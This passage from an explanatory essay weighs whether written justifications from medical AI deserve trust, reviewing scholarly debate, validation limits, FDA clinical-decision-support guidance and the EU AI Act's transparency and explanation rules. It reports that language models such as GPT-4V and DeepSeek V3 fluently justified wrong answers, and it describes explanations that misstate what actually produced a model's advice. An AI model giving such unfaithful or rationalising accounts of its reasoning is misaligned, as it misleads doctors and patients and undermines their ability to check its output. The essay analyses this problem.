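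Babic and colleagues argued in 2021 that post-hoc explanations are "fool's gold", rationalisations that provide only "ersatz" understanding and discourage users from questioning the output. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues that seems to support this. In that study, explanation tools produced reassuring results even for completely untrained models. An untrained model has no medical knowledge, so a sensible-looking heat map of its "reasoning" can't reflect any. The objection is at least as serious for written explanations, since GPT-4V and DeepSeek V3 both justified wrong answers that another system had produced.

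Ghassemi and colleagues, also in 2021, objected that knowing how a model reached its answer doesn't show that the answer is true. This objection would apply even to a perfectly faithful explanation. They conclude that explanations can't justify trust in individual decisions and that hospitals should rely on validation, which means testing the model on many cases with known answers.

They are right about heat maps, but a written justification can contain medical claims a doctor can check, as in the warfarin example. A doctor who confirms such a claim relies on pharmacology rather than the model.

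Validation has limits too. If a model is right 95% of the time, a doctor can expect about 50 wrong answers in 1,000 but doesn't know which ones. Validation is also harder for a chatbot than for software that only looks for pneumonia. Measuring an error rate of about 2% to within one percentage point takes roughly 750 cases. A hospital that used a chatbot for ten kinds of question would need 7,500 cases and would have to repeat the work whenever the developer replaced the model. Validation is still the better foundation, because fluent writing can't improve a measured error rate.

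### The defence

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning, but argue that they can still give users a "functional understanding" of it. On their account, a doctor who can predict how the output would change with a different input understands the system to some degree. They cite a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations improved the ability to make such predictions. They also quote the philosopher Andrés Páez, who notes that idealisations in science are useful despite being literally false.

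The comparison with science has a weakness. An approximation is much safer when somebody has tested where it fails. A physicist who ignores air resistance knows the result will be wrong for a feather, but a doctor reading a justification usually doesn't know what it leaves out.

Babic and colleagues still go too far if they mean that the understanding people get from post-hoc explanations is always illusory. In the tests by Mayne and colleagues, written explanations helped observers predict a model's next answer, although the observers were other models and some explanations misled all of them. A hospital or developer could measure whether a particular system's explanations give real understanding.

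Hatherley and colleagues also argue that explanations can make clinicians working with AI more accurate. Their main evidence is the 4.7-point gain from heat maps in the lung-lesion experiment. They also repeat the claim that heat maps helped experts overrule wrong predictions, but this did not hold for the radiologists. They acknowledge contrary evidence, including studies in which explanations sometimes made people working with AI perform worse (Jesus and colleagues, 2021) and sometimes increased automation bias (Vered and colleagues, 2023). Their conclusion that explanations help "under some conditions" is sound. It supports allowing explanations where tests show a benefit, but not a general requirement, which would also apply where explanations do harm.

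The last part of the defence concerns doctors who have to justify following an AI's advice. Hatherley and colleagues suggest combining post-hoc explanations with what Theunissen and Browning call "institutional explanations", which cover who built the system, why they designed it that way and how they tried to avoid bias. A hospital could add information about the system's reliability, training data and known weaknesses. This is good advice, but most of the justification would then come from the system's record, as Ghassemi and colleagues want, rather than from the post-hoc explanation.

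In a footnote, Hatherley and colleagues describe a manager who rejects an upgrade, citing a lack of money, when the real worry is how the change would affect the manager's own role. Lack of money may be a good reason to reject the upgrade, but because it wasn't the actual reason, the decision wouldn't change if money became available.

Suppose a model advises a doctor against prescribing an antibiotic and explains that the patient takes warfarin. The doctor then learns that the patient stopped taking it months ago. Correcting the record should change the advice if the warfarin produced it, but otherwise the model may repeat the advice with a new reason. The original explanation was medically sound, but the doctor couldn't tell from it what would change the model's answer.

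### Does the comparison with human experts hold?

Human experts' explanations are often biased and can encourage overconfidence, yet medicine relies on them. Hatherley and colleagues see no reason to hold post-hoc explanations to a higher standard.

A language model can generate an argument for almost any answer. People rationalise too, but a colleague who has examined a patient usually believes the diagnosis they are defending and may struggle to defend a poor one. They may also have to defend it again when the test results come back.

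The difference affects how much a good explanation should reassure a doctor. For the imaginary model that convincingly defended 80% of its wrong answers, a convincing explanation raised the chance of a right answer only from 80% to 82%. If a colleague with the same accuracy convincingly defended only 40% of their wrong answers, the chance would rise to 90%. These numbers are invented, and a comparison would have to measure how well doctors and models defend their own mistakes.

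A model that justifies its answer may be more like a lawyer than a colleague. A judge can learn a lot from a lawyer's argument because it brings together facts and sources that the judge can check. But the judge doesn't treat eloquence as evidence that the client is right, and also hears the other side. Doctors can use a model's justification in much the same way.

The comparison also omits most of the reasons for trusting human experts. Doctors have passed exams, hold licences, answer for their mistakes and work with colleagues who know how reliable they are. If AI should meet the same standard, it needs equivalent safeguards, and validation comes closer to these than an explanation does. A stricter standard is easier to justify for a widely used model, because it can repeat the same mistake in hundreds of hospitals.

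### What the US rules ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not require an explanation from every medical AI system. Instead, a doctor's ability to review the reasons for a recommendation helps determine whether the FDA regulates the software as a medical device at all. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. The agency's current, non-binding interpretation is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January. Exempt software must meet four conditions:

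- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart recordings.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to health professionals, not to patients.
- It enables them "to independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they don't primarily rely on it.

Software that reads X-rays or photographs of moles is therefore a device, however good its explanations are. A text-only tool for the warfarin question might be exempt. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A tool for suspected meningitis probably wouldn't be exempt, because the FDA thinks doctors are unlikely to have time to review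 the basis for an urgent recommendation. According to National Law Review, many healthcare situations could count as time-critical.

To meet the review condition, the FDA recommends that developers identify the software's inputs and describe in plain language how they built and tested it and what data they used. For each patient, the software should show the relevant findings and any missing information.

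One of the agency's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but it fails the condition because doctors can't see what information it takes from the patient's record, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which "key variables" influenced its recommendations. A tool for end-stage kidney disease passes because it names the guidelines it applies, shows how the patient matches their criteria and reports missing data.

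A paragraph of justification would not satisfy the condition by itself, because the agency also recommends disclosing the inputs and validation results. If a developer disclosed those too, whether a fluent but unfaithful explanation would be enough depends on how "basis" is interpreted. If it means reasons and sources that a doctor can check, a sound argument citing a real guideline might be enough, even if the model had used neither. If it means what produced the recommendation, an unfaithful explanation would fail.

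The stricter reading seems closer to the text, which refers to variables that "influenced" recommendations and inputs "used to generate" them. But the agency's recommendations for this condition don't include a test of faithfulness. They mention usability testing, which can show whether doctors understand an explanation but not whether it accurately describes what the model did. So an unfaithful explanation could fail to meet the guidance without anyone noticing.

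### What the EU rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act has separate provisions for people who use a high-risk system and people affected by its output. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage and decisions on eligibility for public healthcare. AI in medical devices mostly counts as high-risk through Annex I, which lists product safety laws.

| Provision | What it requires | Applies from |
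|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Developers make the system transparent enough for a hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately | 2 December 2027 for Annex III, 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
| Article 14 | Developers make human oversight possible, including awareness of automation bias | The same dates |
| Article 86 | The organisation using the system explains a decision to the person affected (Annex III only) | 2 August 2026 on a literal reading |

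The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk obligations to these later dates, partly because technical standards were late. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that medical devices remain under the high-risk rules. Systems already on the market when the obligations begin generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Replacing the underlying language model could well count as such a change, though that too is an interpretation.

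Article 13 doesn't require an explanation of each answer. A developer could comply by giving clear instructions about what the output means, how accurate it is and when it tends to fail. If the developer includes explanations, unfaithful ones arguably breach the article because they lead doctors to misinterpret the output. The developer might reply that its instructions warned doctors not to treat the explanations as a record of the model's reasoning. The obligation doesn't apply yet, so no court or regulator has enforced it.

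*Article 86* of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It also covers only the AI uses listed in Annex III, so a patient whose doctor followed a wrong AI diagnosis generally can't use it. EU data protection law has separate rules for fully automated decisions, but these don't normally cover a diagnosis that a doctor makes with AI advice.

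Suppose an emergency department uses AI to help rank patients, and a man with chest pain waits four hours because he received a low priority. The hospital might tell him that a nurse saw the AI's low score, read its explanation that his ECG was normal, and agreed. That could be true of the nurse's decision even if the ECG had no effect on the score. The AI's explanation would then be unfaithful, but it would still be one of the real reasons for the decision because the nurse believed it.

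On a lenient reading, the hospital would satisfy Article 86 even if nobody knew why the model gave the man a low score. On a stricter reading, it would not, because an explanation of the AI's role isn't "meaningful" unless it includes what produced the score. Forwarding the model's text to the patient would probably not satisfy either reading, because the text wouldn't explain how the hospital had used the AI.

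The starting date of Article 86 is also open to interpretation. The European Union postponed only parts of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is outside that chapter, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in a postponed part, so a hospital could argue that the right has nothing to apply to until December 2027.

If the right already applies, hospitals may lack the information they need to write these explanations. According to the compliance guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, they depend on information that developers supply under Article 13. Developers don't yet have to supply it.

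Standards might eventually clarify what counts as sufficient transparency. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for the high-risk rules, and it covers quality management.

The rules for medical devices may also change before they take effect. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that in December 2025 the European Commission proposed making medical device law the main framework for these products instead of the AI Act. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the proposal. TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, warns that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients, though its members have a commercial interest in independent testing. Redacción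 Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that Parliament would vote on the reform in December. Until the reform is settled, developers of diagnostic software can't be sure whether Article 13 will govern their explanations in 2028.
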